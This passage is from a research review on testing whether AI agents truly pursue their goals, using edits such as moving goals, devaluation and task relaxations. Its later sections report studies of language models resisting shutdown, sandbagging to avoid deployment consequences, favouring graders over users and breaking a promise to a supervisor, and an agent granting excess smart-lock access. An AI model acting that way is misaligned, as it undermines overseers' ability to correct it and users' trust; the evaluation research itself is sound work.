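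The theorem is probably more useful for pruning the list of rival hypotheses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists reward functions that a tester cannot distinguish by behaviour, including those that differ only by a potential. For example, one agent may value only the goal, while another also likes each step closer and dislikes each step away equally. Both have the same optimal policies in every environment, so the tester can treat them as one hypothesis.

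### Long histories and outside pressure

An agent with a standing goal should also pursue it just as well on its fiftieth step as on its first. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having four language models each manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and every available stock suited one goal or the other. They then gave it news articles and emails that promoted the opposite goal without ordering it to change.

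Each run under pressure had a matching run without it. If φ_b is the share of the available money that went into stocks suited to the goal in the run without pressure, and φ_e the share in the run with it, the drift score is

GD = max(φ_b − φ_e, 0).

A model that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. The formula turns negative differences into zeros before averaging, so random variation alone would give a slightly positive score.

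All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the model that the goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift substantially.

A model may have good reason to act on such messages. In one of them, a pension fund trustee warns that the fund will lose its mandate unless it returns to ordinary investment criteria. A manager who cares about emissions might comply to keep control of the money, and one who follows instructions might take the email as a sign of what the employer now wants. An edit is relevant if it changes what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions. The stricter instructions remove some of this ambiguity, so drift that persists under them is better evidence that the agent is only weakly committed to the goal.

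In a second experiment, the instructions told the models to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most models drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, but in the hardest condition it failed to sell most of its old ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they removed the record of the first phase but left the stocks in the portfolio, drift no longer grew with the length of that phase. But when they kept the incoming messages and replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of these strings. The models seem to have been partly replayers, copying the pattern of their earlier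 behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not significant.

Newer models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the first experiment under strict instructions with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. When the takeover followed a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 returned to the goal. The others generally spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

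The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to see insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over. However, a model that puts the sickest patients first may be objecting to its instructions rather than lapsing, and a drift score cannot distinguish the two.

### Reworded requests

Rewording a request is the most familiar invariance edit for a language model. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), later published as *TAI3*, applies it to agents that carry out requests by calling software tools. The method sorts the possible values of each tool input into valid, invalid, and missing or vague, and writes a plain request for each kind. The agent should carry out a valid request, refuse an invalid one, and ask for details when something is missing. A language model then rewords the request to make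 it confusing without changing what the user wants, and a further check discards any version that changes it. A small model ranks the remaining versions by how hard it is for that model to recover the user's intent, and the agent receives the hardest one.

The team tested 80 tool functions for finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. With valid requests, an agent built on GPT-4o mini made at least one error in 55% to 72% of cases, depending on the field, but each case could include up to five rewordings. If every rewording had the same independent chance of causing an error, a 63% chance of at least one error in five would mean about an 18% chance for each. The rewordings were also chosen to be difficult.

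Some of these edits probably did change the request. One strategy the method found was to replace a clear choice of travel class with vague words suggesting more comfort. A human travel agent would have to ask which class the customer meant, so the request is now incomplete and the AI agent should respond differently. The check for such changes relied on a language model's judgement. Huang and colleagues found false alarms among reworded sentences, which is a reason to have people check a sample as well.

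Many of the errors also look like lapses of skill. One agent, asked to set a smart lock to let a guest in for an hour the next morning, entered 29 February in a year that had no such date. Two other errors with the same lock may have a different cause. When the user wanted a guest to have access every week, which the lock didn't support, the agent granted permanent access. When the user said only "tomorrow", it granted access for the whole day. Both times it gave more access than the user had asked for and didn't check first. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if an agent kept making this kind of error across many requests, the tester would need to consider another hypothesis, that the agent's goal is to complete the request without having to ask.

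## Edits that should change a goal-pursuing agent's behaviour

On the small grid, invariance tests alone cannot expose the random walker or the agent that heads for the square opposite its start. To catch them, the tester has to change something that matters to the goal and predict what an agent pursuing that goal would do differently. At least five kinds of edit can do this.

| Edit | What the goal hypothesis predicts | What would count against it |
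|---|---|---|
| Move the goal | The agent ends up at the new place | It goes to the old place |
| Block the usual route | It takes the best remaining route | It gets stuck at the obstacle |
| Make the outcome worthless | It stops working for the outcome | It works as hard as before |
| Cut the link between act and outcome | It stops acting, if acting costs anything | It acts as often as before |
| Remove the need for a subgoal | It skips the subgoal | It fetches a key when there is no door |

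An agent pursuing a goal doesn't have to react to such an edit immediately. Let A(s) be the set of best actions in state s before the edit, and A′(s) the set afterwards. If the two sets share an action, the agent can take it and lose nothing. The goal hypothesis requires a change only in states where the sets share no action, so the tester should identify those states before running the test.

### Moving the goal and blocking the route

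Suppose the tester moves the goal on the 5-by-5 grid from column 5, row 3 to column 3, row 5 and leaves the lamp behind. The new goal is also four moves from the start. Right was the only best first move before the edit, but now up is equally good, so a goal-seeker can still make the same first two moves. It doesn't have to leave its old route until column 3, row 3, where up is the only best move. A tester who compared just the first two moves could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the edit. If the goal were instead at column 1, row 5, directly above the start, the tester could see from the first move whether the agent had responded to the edit.

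In a second test, the goal stays at column 5, row 3, and a wall fills the square at column 3, row 3. The shortest route increases from four moves to six because the agent has to step into another row and back. There are eight such routes, and all of them leave the original route before the agent reaches column 3.

| Candidate | Goal alone moves to column 3, row 5 | Wall at column 3, row 3 |
|---|---|---|
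| Goal-seeker | reaches the goal in 4 moves | reaches the goal in 6 moves |
| Replayer | stops at the old goal square | gets stuck at column 2 |
| Always-right agent | stays at the old goal square | gets stuck at column 2 |
| Lamp-follower | goes to the lamp | reaches the goal in 6 moves |
| Opposite-square agent | goes to the old goal square | reaches the goal in 6 moves |
| Random walker | reaches the goal in 4 moves about 2% of the time | reaches the goal in 6 moves about 0.2% of the time |

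Moving the goal exposes all five rivals. Adding the wall doesn't expose the lamp-follower, or the opposite-square agent if that agent can get round obstacles, as assumed in the table. But it would expose an agent that had memorised one route for each goal position on an open grid, because that agent would reach the goal wherever it was moved but get stuck at the wall.

In both tests, the relation has to specify where the agent ends up. If it required only a different route, the random walker would nearly always pass, since two of its runs begin with the same four moves only once in 256 times. An agent following a rule such as "go right, and go up if something is in the way" also takes a new route when the wall appears. It goes round the wall and along row 4 to the right-hand edge, then up again, away from the goal.

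The goal's new position also matters. If the tester moved the goal to column 3, row 3, the replayer, the always-right agent, the lamp-follower and the opposite-square agent would all run into it on their way to column 5. Many of the randomly placed coins in CoinRun were similarly in the agent's way.

### Spoiling the outcome and cutting its link to the action

An agent that follows the goal to a new square is tracking the goal, but it might do so regardless of the goal's value. Psychologists have studied a similar question in rats that press levers for food. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal performs a goal-directed action with the goal in memory, because the action brings it closer to a reward. It performs a habit more automatically, without the goal in memory, even if the habit leads to the same reward. *Translational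 studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* identifies two parts of goal-directed action, knowing what the action causes and valuing the result. An experimenter can change either one without changing the other.

Outcome devaluation makes an outcome less valuable to the agent. In an early experiment by Adams, described in *Investigating habits*, animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the animals came to dislike it. Finally, the animals could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

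The final test has to withhold the food, because otherwise even an animal acting from habit could learn from the unpleasant result to stop pressing. Without the food, the animal has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings the food and that the food makes it ill. Any animal also presses less over time when it gets no reward, so the fair comparison is with animals that have no reason to dislike the food.

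*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the experiment with numerical rewards. Pressing the lever and then entering the food magazine gives a reward of 1, and any other order gives nothing. After the poisoning, the food is worth −1. If the discount factor is 0.9, for example, and we count only the next piece of food, pressing the lever is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 during training. After the poisoning, an agent that calculates the value of pressing from its consequences gets 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and doesn't press. An agent that has only stored the value 0.9 still presses, because that value hasn't changed: the agent has never pressed the lever and received poisoned food.

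Real animals can behave either way. According to the same paper, Adams found that moderately trained animals responded to devaluation but heavily trained ones did not, and many later studies have replicated this. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) connects the difference in people to model-based learning, which means working out what an action will lead to, as the first simulated agent does. If artificial agents change similarly with practice, the result of a devaluation test on an early version may not hold for a later one.

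The goal-seeker on the small grid would fail a devaluation test, because it would still take a shortest route to the goal if the goal became worthless. This contradicts the hypothesis that it wants what the goal brings, but not the hypothesis that it goes to the goal square. Rats in mazes raise the same issue. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that psychologists traditionally regarded a rat that always turns the same way as acting from habit, and one that heads for a place as acting with a purpose. But a rat may also run to a familiar place when it no longer wants the food there, so psychologists can add devaluation to either task.

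A later design, by Balleine and Dickinson, uses two rewards. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, an animal learns, for example, to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it wants of one reward. After eating its fill of pellets, a goal-directed animal should favour the chain. Comparing the two actions rules out sleepiness or a general loss of hunger as the explanation, because either would reduce both actions. A tester can do the same with an artificial agent by giving it two targets and making one worthless.

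Contingency degradation changes the other ingredient, the link between the action and its result. The animal likes the food as much as ever, but the food now arrives whether or not it presses the lever. A simple measure of the link is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 30% of the minutes in which it presses the lever and never otherwise, so ΔP = 0.3. If the experimenter also starts giving it pellets in 30% of the other minutes, ΔP falls to 0 and pressing is wasted effort. In experiments of this kind the animals pressed less, so they were evidently tracking what pressing achieved.

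Both tests depend on the edit having worked. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has eaten a few crisps but still wants more has good reason to keep working for them. Before calling the behaviour a habit, the experimenter should offer the reward directly and see whether the person or animal refuses it.

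This is harder to do with artificial agents. A trained policy has no appetite to satisfy, and changing its rewards has no effect once it has stopped learning. A language model can read that an outcome is no longer worth anything, but it may treat that information as an instruction. If a user says that nobody needs a report any more and the model stops working on it, the model may have understood the remark as a request to stop. The rat gets no such instruction, so the closest equivalent for a language model is to change what it believes without telling it what to do.

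### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A language model trained by reinforcement learning may be pursuing what its developers want or whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two goals lead to the same behaviour, just as the coin and the right-hand end did in CoinRun. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

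The simplest way to give a model a belief about the grader's preference would be to state that preference in the prompt, but models may see through it. In one such trial, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The researchers instead trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, in which the belief was true. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

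The beliefs concerned Python style, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop. The team first taught the models about one party at a time. This failed because the models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

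The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, and that another party D prefers the opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's code has the feature f, then

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

The gap is positive when a model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the other party. A model's own preference for comprehensions largely cancels out because it raises both rates. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues replaced each rate with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.

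The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All four came from one run meant to improve the model's abilities, and none had gone through safety training. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and also set these three against one another. On average over 14 coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three opponents, while the gaps among those three changed much less.

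The trend was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The small changes between the other parties are also weaker evidence than they may seem. If a model has no preference between users and EU law, paying more attention to the documents leaves the gap between them at zero. But it would enlarge an existing lean towards the grader, even if the model cared no more about the grader than before. Later checkpoints did mention the documents' content more often in their reasoning. The gap favouring the grader still grew when the researchers counted only runs in which a model recalled the preferences correctly, but this filter left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's runs on each of the ten tasks added for the o3 tests.

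Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy was taught the reverse. Each then had a programming task that it could finish only with a tool it had just promised a supervisor never to use. At the late checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. The pattern was similar in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report.

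The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so almost all of the change came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. A tester who saw only that copy would have found that it nearly always kept its promise, and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

The team checked the method on models with known dispositions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. With this training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted cheating more thoroughly. The method did less well on a model that the team had trained to please users. On three of four coding tasks, this model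 slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did and the extra training had not fully overcome it.

A gap near zero is hard to interpret, because the model may not care about the grader or may not have recalled the documents while writing code. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times before the results were reliable. Their evidence of a trend comes from a single training run. The method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

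### Why some models resist shutdown

One way to tell whether an agent pursues something only as a means is to remove the end it serves. If an agent fetches a key only to open a door, it should leave the key alone when there is no door. Similarly, if an AI model interferes with attempts to shut it down only so that it can finish its task, it should accept being shut down once the task is done.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfere with a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why, using a similar set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it was told that its next request would shut down the machine, which would prevent it from submitting anything. The researchers counted a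 run as compliant only if the model made that request straight away. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus notice that the operators will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
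| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Nobody had asked the model to accept the shutdown, so the 7% does not mean that it disobeyed in the other 93% of runs. In some of those runs, it tried to submit its answers early or save them.

The last condition, in which the shutdown comes after the maths problems, is the most informative. A model whose goal is to keep running for its own sake has as much reason to avoid this shutdown as an earlier one, but a model whose goal is to finish the problems has no reason to avoid it. Gemini complied every time, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive, at least in this setting.

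The notice about wiping the model is a less convincing test. If the model wanted to survive, higher stakes should have made it resist more. But the researchers raised the stakes only under the instruction that had already brought compliance to 100%, and a model with a moderate wish to survive could still comply with so firm an instruction. It would have been better to raise the stakes under the weaker instruction, where 16% of runs still failed to comply.

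Google DeepMind concluded that the models were unsure which instruction to put first, and that this explains the resistance better than a survival drive does. The study does not rule out a mild preference for survival.

Palisade's own, much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions not to. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the researchers worded the instruction. Models were also less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

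These results conflict less than they appear to. An instruction not to interfere with shutdown is weaker than an instruction to put shutdown before everything else, and when Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own set-up, that wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's. Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks. Still, it is hard to attribute a 97% rate to ambiguity alone when the instructions explicitly forbid the behaviour.

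The more serious disagreement is about what full compliance shows. A model that obeys a clear instruction to allow shutdown may still reason instrumentally, valuing staying on because it would help it finish its task. Suppose the model gives weight v to finishing the task and weight w to the instruction, and complies when w is greater than v. A stronger instruction raises w, so full compliance does not show that v is zero.

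The other conditions suggest that v was well above zero. Unless it was instructed to accept the shutdown, the model rarely did so while it still had answers to submit. It always accepted the shutdown after submitting them. When it did not follow the weaker instruction, its written reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or at least save its progress. The experiments are therefore evidence against the model pursuing survival as an end in itself, but they support the hypothesis that it was pursuing its task and treated shutdown as an obstacle.

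Resistance to shutdown is less worrying if one clear sentence reliably stops it, because developers can include that sentence in every prompt. But many other things can get in the way of a task, and developers cannot foresee them all. Training on longer tasks may also strengthen this kind of reasoning. In these experiments, the model got both its task and its limits from the prompt, so they don't test whether an instruction would override a goal acquired in training. A tester could find out by training a model to pursue a goal and then repeating the conditions in the table.

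Self-preservation is also one possible explanation when a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Model Incrimination* points out that worrying behaviour can have an innocent cause, such as confusion. For example, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya gave DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 an arithmetic test. The documentation stated that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of its knowledge removed. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%, although R1 could get nearly every question right. But the models had also read that the researchers wanted to see whether the models could be deployed, which they could have taken as a request to stay below the limit.

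After Gerson and Aditya removed that remark and made other changes to clarify what they wanted, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. They concluded that the low scores were entirely due to confusion about the user's intent. That may be right, but the other changes also made the threat less prominent. In one version, they lengthened the documentation and moved the consequences of a high score to a list of past changes at the end. A model that cared about being deployed might have done well on this test because it overlooked the threat.

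*Why did my model do that* describes such edits as the most effective way its researchers found to check a model's motives, but warns that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed. One remedy is to ask the model after the test what would happen to it if it scored above 50%. Højmark and colleagues similarly asked their retrained models which party preferred what. If the model can't answer, its good score is no evidence about whether it wants to be deployed.

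## Edits that make the task easier or harder

An agent that misses its goal after an edit may have been unable to reach it. Testers can address this doubt by choosing an edit that makes the task easier. Suppose a simulated car gets through heavy traffic safely, then crashes when the tester removes one of the other cars and changes nothing else. The tester can conclude that the crash was avoidable without knowing the best way to drive, because the same driving as before would have got the car through.

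### Failing when success was possible

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), Eniser, Gros and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test for learned policies. Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails, for example by crashing, when it starts in state s, and let F\*(s) be the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve from s. Some failures are unavoidable, so a failure counts against the policy only if F(π, s) is greater than F\*(s). But finding F\*(s) means solving the task perfectly. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) had approached this problem with optimistic and pessimistic bounds. Eniser's team instead compares the policy with itself on a harder version of the task.

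State t relaxes state s, meaning that the task is no harder from t, if for every policy π_s there is a policy π_t that succeeds from t under every random seed for which π_s succeeds from s. The seed is a number that fixes all the chance events in a simulator, so that a run can be repeated exactly. In the traffic example, π_t can copy the driving of π_s.

If t relaxes s and the agent fails more often from t than from s, it fails from t more often than necessary. The proof has three steps.

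1. Take the best policy from s, which fails with probability F\*(s). By the definition, some policy succeeds from t under all the same seeds, so it fails no more often. The best policy from t is at least as good as that one, so F\*(t) ≤ F\*(s).
2. The agent cannot do better from s than the best policy, so F\*(s) ≤ F(π, s).
3. By assumption, F(π, s) < F(π, t).

Together these give

F\*(t) ≤ F\*(s) ≤ F(π, s) < F(π, t).

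The inequalities also give a minimum for how much of the failure was avoidable. If the agent fails in 10% of runs from s and 25% from t, a better policy could have cut the rate for t by at least 15 percentage points.

The tester can also compare single runs. If the agent succeeds from s and fails from t under the same seed, some policy would have succeeded from t under that seed. This is weaker evidence of a defect, because the decision that led to the failure may have been the right one given the other possible outcomes.

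When nothing depends on chance, any state t from which success is possible relaxes every other state, including states much closer to the goal, so the definition is broader than it sounds. The tester only needs to know that the agent could have succeeded from t.

### Easier for whom?

Success on the harder task is evidence that the agent didn't lack ability, so a failure on the easier one counts more strongly against the goal hypothesis. Everitt and colleagues measured ability with separate subtasks, whereas here the evidence of ability is the agent's own success. But the proof concerns what some policy could do from t, and this agent may not have learned that policy. The easier state may be unfamiliar to the agent, or it may require a skill that the harder one didn't.

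Atari games show how serious this limit is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the original games, then tested them without further training on versions they had simplified by altering the games' memory. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent.

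On 15 games with one altered version each, IMPALA, the steadiest of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10. About 130 people, each assigned to one game, practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in one, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout.

The study's design partly explains the contrast between people and agents. The researchers chose games in which they expected people to cope and most agents had done worse, so the results don't show how often agents fail on easier tasks in general. Everyone also played the altered version last, after the most practice. Still, these choices don't easily explain why a trained agent does badly at crossing a road with no moving traffic.

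Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, but such an agent can still have the right goal. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier research found that agents use the paddle to judge where the ball is. An agent that does this may well be trying to return the ball, but it loses track of it when the paddle stops. The Freeway agent had never seen a stationary car, so it too may have had the right goal.

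Kangaroo is a better test of goals. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching them. According to Blüml's team, agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. Removing the monkeys makes the task easier for an agent that is trying to reach the joey but leaves nothing to do for one that is trying to fight monkeys. The goal hypothesis and its rival therefore predict different behaviour, for reasons that have little to do with skill.

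### Three games and their unavoidable crashes

Eniser's team tested neural networks on three simulated tasks. In Highway, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without a collision. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land on its legs, and in BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground without falling.

The program first builds a pool of varied starting states. It takes a random number of steps from an initial state or from a state already in the pool, and keeps the resulting state if it differs enough from those already collected. For each state t in the pool, it then estimates how often the agent fails from t and from up to 500 random harder versions of t, made for example by adding a car at a safe distance. If the agent fails less often on any harder version, the program reports t as a defect. A faster variant compares single runs with the same random seed instead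 of estimating failure rates.

| Game | What makes it easier | Avoidable failures found under one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Removing a car ahead | 71.2 |
| LunarLander | Lowering the ground | 59.1 |
| BipedalWalker | Smoothing the ground | 13.3 |

The figures are averages over eight test sessions of 24 hours each. Highway is simple enough for a program to compute the best possible result from every state, so the researchers could measure how many defects their test had missed. A perfect test would have found 79.8 defects under one seed, compared with the 71.2 in the table. With failure rates instead of single runs, the relaxation test found 553.2 defects on average, 94% of the perfect test's 588.7. In a later rerun, reported in the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, Enişer (2025), *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, the relaxation test found 631.6 and the perfect test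 650.1.

The proof applies to true failure rates, but the program estimated each rate from only 50 runs. With up to 500 comparisons per state, a harder version will sometimes show a lower failure rate by chance, so a few of the reported defects may not be real.

Raw failure counts are a poor measure of an agent because they include failures it could not have avoided. In LunarLander, the researchers searched for a way to save the lander from the states where the agent had crashed. They found that in at least half the crashes, random actions had already put the lander in a position from which no policy could land it.

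The team also tried a rule that compares actions instead of outcomes. If the agent succeeds on the harder version, it should make the same move on the easier one. With this rule, they found only 40.3 genuine defects on Highway under one seed. The rule also raises false alarms, because a car with more room can safely make a different move.

How well this works depends on whether the edits really are relaxations. Enişer argues that in each game the decisions that avoid a crash on the harder version also avoid one on the easier version. This is convincing for traffic, since the other cars keep to their lanes and speeds, but less so for the lander. The engine firings that set it down gently on high ground would leave it still in the air above low ground. A good policy can probably land from there, but not by repeating the same actions. BipedalWalker needs less of an argument because its motors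 have no random effects, so it is enough that the robot could cross the smoother ground in some way.

### How large the edit should be

Eniser and colleagues make only one small edit per comparison, because a violation requires the agent to succeed on the harder version of a task and fail on the easier one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on the harder version and 91% on a slightly easier one. If the outcomes are independent, about 8% of pairs (0.90 × 0.09) will be violations. If a larger edit raises its success rate on the easier version to 99%, the figure drops to 0.9%. Similarly, an agent that fails on a task will rarely succeed on a much harder one.

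This reasoning suits agents that fail only in scattered lapses, which reveal little about their goals. A lander that nearly always lands softly is not aiming for something else when it occasionally crashes. Agents that depend on a shortcut behave differently. In Freeway, the drastic simplification of stopping every car exposed failures that removing a single car might have missed. To test a goal, the tester should choose an edit that separates it from a named alternative, even if the edit is large, and check that the agent can handle whatever is new in the easier version.

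### Relaxations that a program can find

Somebody has to think of each relaxation, which is easy for obstacles, fuel or deadlines. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues used a program to derive relaxations for classical planning problems. In these problems, a finite list of variables describes the world, each action has stated conditions, effects and a cost, and nothing happens by chance.

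The program looks for simulation relations. State t simulates state s if every action possible in s is also possible in t and leads from t to a state that simulates the one it leads to from s. Any plan that works from s therefore also works from t, so t relaxes s. For example, a truck with a full tank can make any trip that the same truck can make with half a tank, and it still has more fuel afterwards.

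Eisenhut and colleagues use a version of this idea that also measures how much easier t is. Let h\*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from s, and c(s) the cost of the agent's own plan. A dominance function D gives a guaranteed lower bound on the difference between the two states:

D(s, t) ≤ h\*(s) − h\*(t).

If c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t), the agent's plan from t is needlessly expensive. To see why, replace D(s, t) with the larger quantity h\*(s) − h\*(t) and rearrange:

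c(t) − h\*(t) > c(s) − h\*(s) ≥ 0.

The agent therefore wastes more from t than from s, and since its waste from s is at least zero, it must waste something from t. The bound is useful even when t is the harder state. If D(s, t) = −2, reaching the goal from t requires at most 2 more units than from s, so an agent that uses 5 more units from t than from s has wasted at least 3 from t.

The program computes D by splitting the variables into small groups, working out a bound for each group and adding the bounds. It can then test a state by changing one variable at a time and running the agent on up to ten of the resulting states. A second method runs fewer new tests and makes more use of old ones. Whenever it finds a plan from one state, it uses D to update the known upper limits on the cost from other states. If the limit for a state falls below the cost of the agent's plan from that state,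 that plan was not optimal.

The researchers tested neural-network policies in nine planning domains. For five of these domains, the table gives the percentage of test states that each method reported as defects.

| Domain | One-variable edits | Shared cost limits | Search for a cheaper plan | Cost limits and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
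| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The percentages are shares of all test states, including those where the agent's plan was the best possible, so a low figure may reflect a good policy or a weak test. Comparing states is faster than searching for a better plan, but it finds fewer defects, and far fewer in Gripper and Storage. When the researchers combined shared limits with a short search, the longer searches took more than half an hour to catch up in three domains. The approach also needs a complete formal description of the task. Nobody has one for an agent that browses the web or works in an office, so testers of such agents must still write their relaxations by hand.

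### A closer start on the small grid

Suppose the goal and the lamp stay at column 5, row 3 of the 5-by-5 grid, and the tester moves the start from column 1, row 3 to column 5, row 2, directly below the goal. The shortest route drops from four moves to one.

| Candidate | From column 1, row 3 | From column 5, row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | reaches the goal in 4 moves | reaches the goal in 1 move |
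| Replayer | reaches the goal in 4 moves | stays where it is |
| Always-right agent | reaches the goal in 4 moves | stays where it is |
| Lamp-follower | reaches the goal in 4 moves | reaches the goal in 1 move |
| Opposite-square agent | reaches the goal in 4 moves | goes to column 1, row 2 |
| Random walker | reaches the goal in 4 moves 0.4% of the time | reaches the goal in 1 move 25% of the time |

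The replayer, the always-right agent and the opposite-square agent all succeed on the longer route and fail on the shorter one. The lamp-follower passes because the lamp is still with the goal. The random walker passes because it, like almost any agent, does better when it starts closer to the goal.

However, the closer start requires a move up, which the original run didn't test, so a goal-seeker without that skill would also fail. The tester can avoid this by choosing a source test that uses every skill the easier version needs. From column 1, row 2, the shortest route takes four moves right and one up. An agent that succeeds from there has shown it can move up, so if it then gets stuck directly below the goal, a missing skill is much less likely to be the reason.

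Comparing costs can also reveal wasted moves that a weaker relation would miss. Suppose a replayer has memorised "right four times, then up". From column 1, row 2, it reaches the goal in five moves. From column 5, row 2, it pushes against the edge four times, then moves up, and also arrives in five moves. It would pass a relation that only requires it to do no worse from the closer start, because it succeeds both times and takes no longer from there. But the closer start needs four fewer moves, so D(s, t) = 4, while c(s) − c(t) = 5 − 5 = 0. The difference is the four moves the replayer wasted from the closer start.

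### Comparing an agent with its earlier versions

A failure is also avoidable if another agent succeeds from the same state. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) takes these other agents from the tested agent's own training run, which produces many intermediate versions anyway. The program keeps 20 of them and runs up to five on each test state, favouring those that have exposed the most defects so far. If any of them reaches the goal more efficiently, the tested agent's plan was not the best. An extended version also joins parts of different agents' routes, which can produce a more efficient plan than any single agent found.

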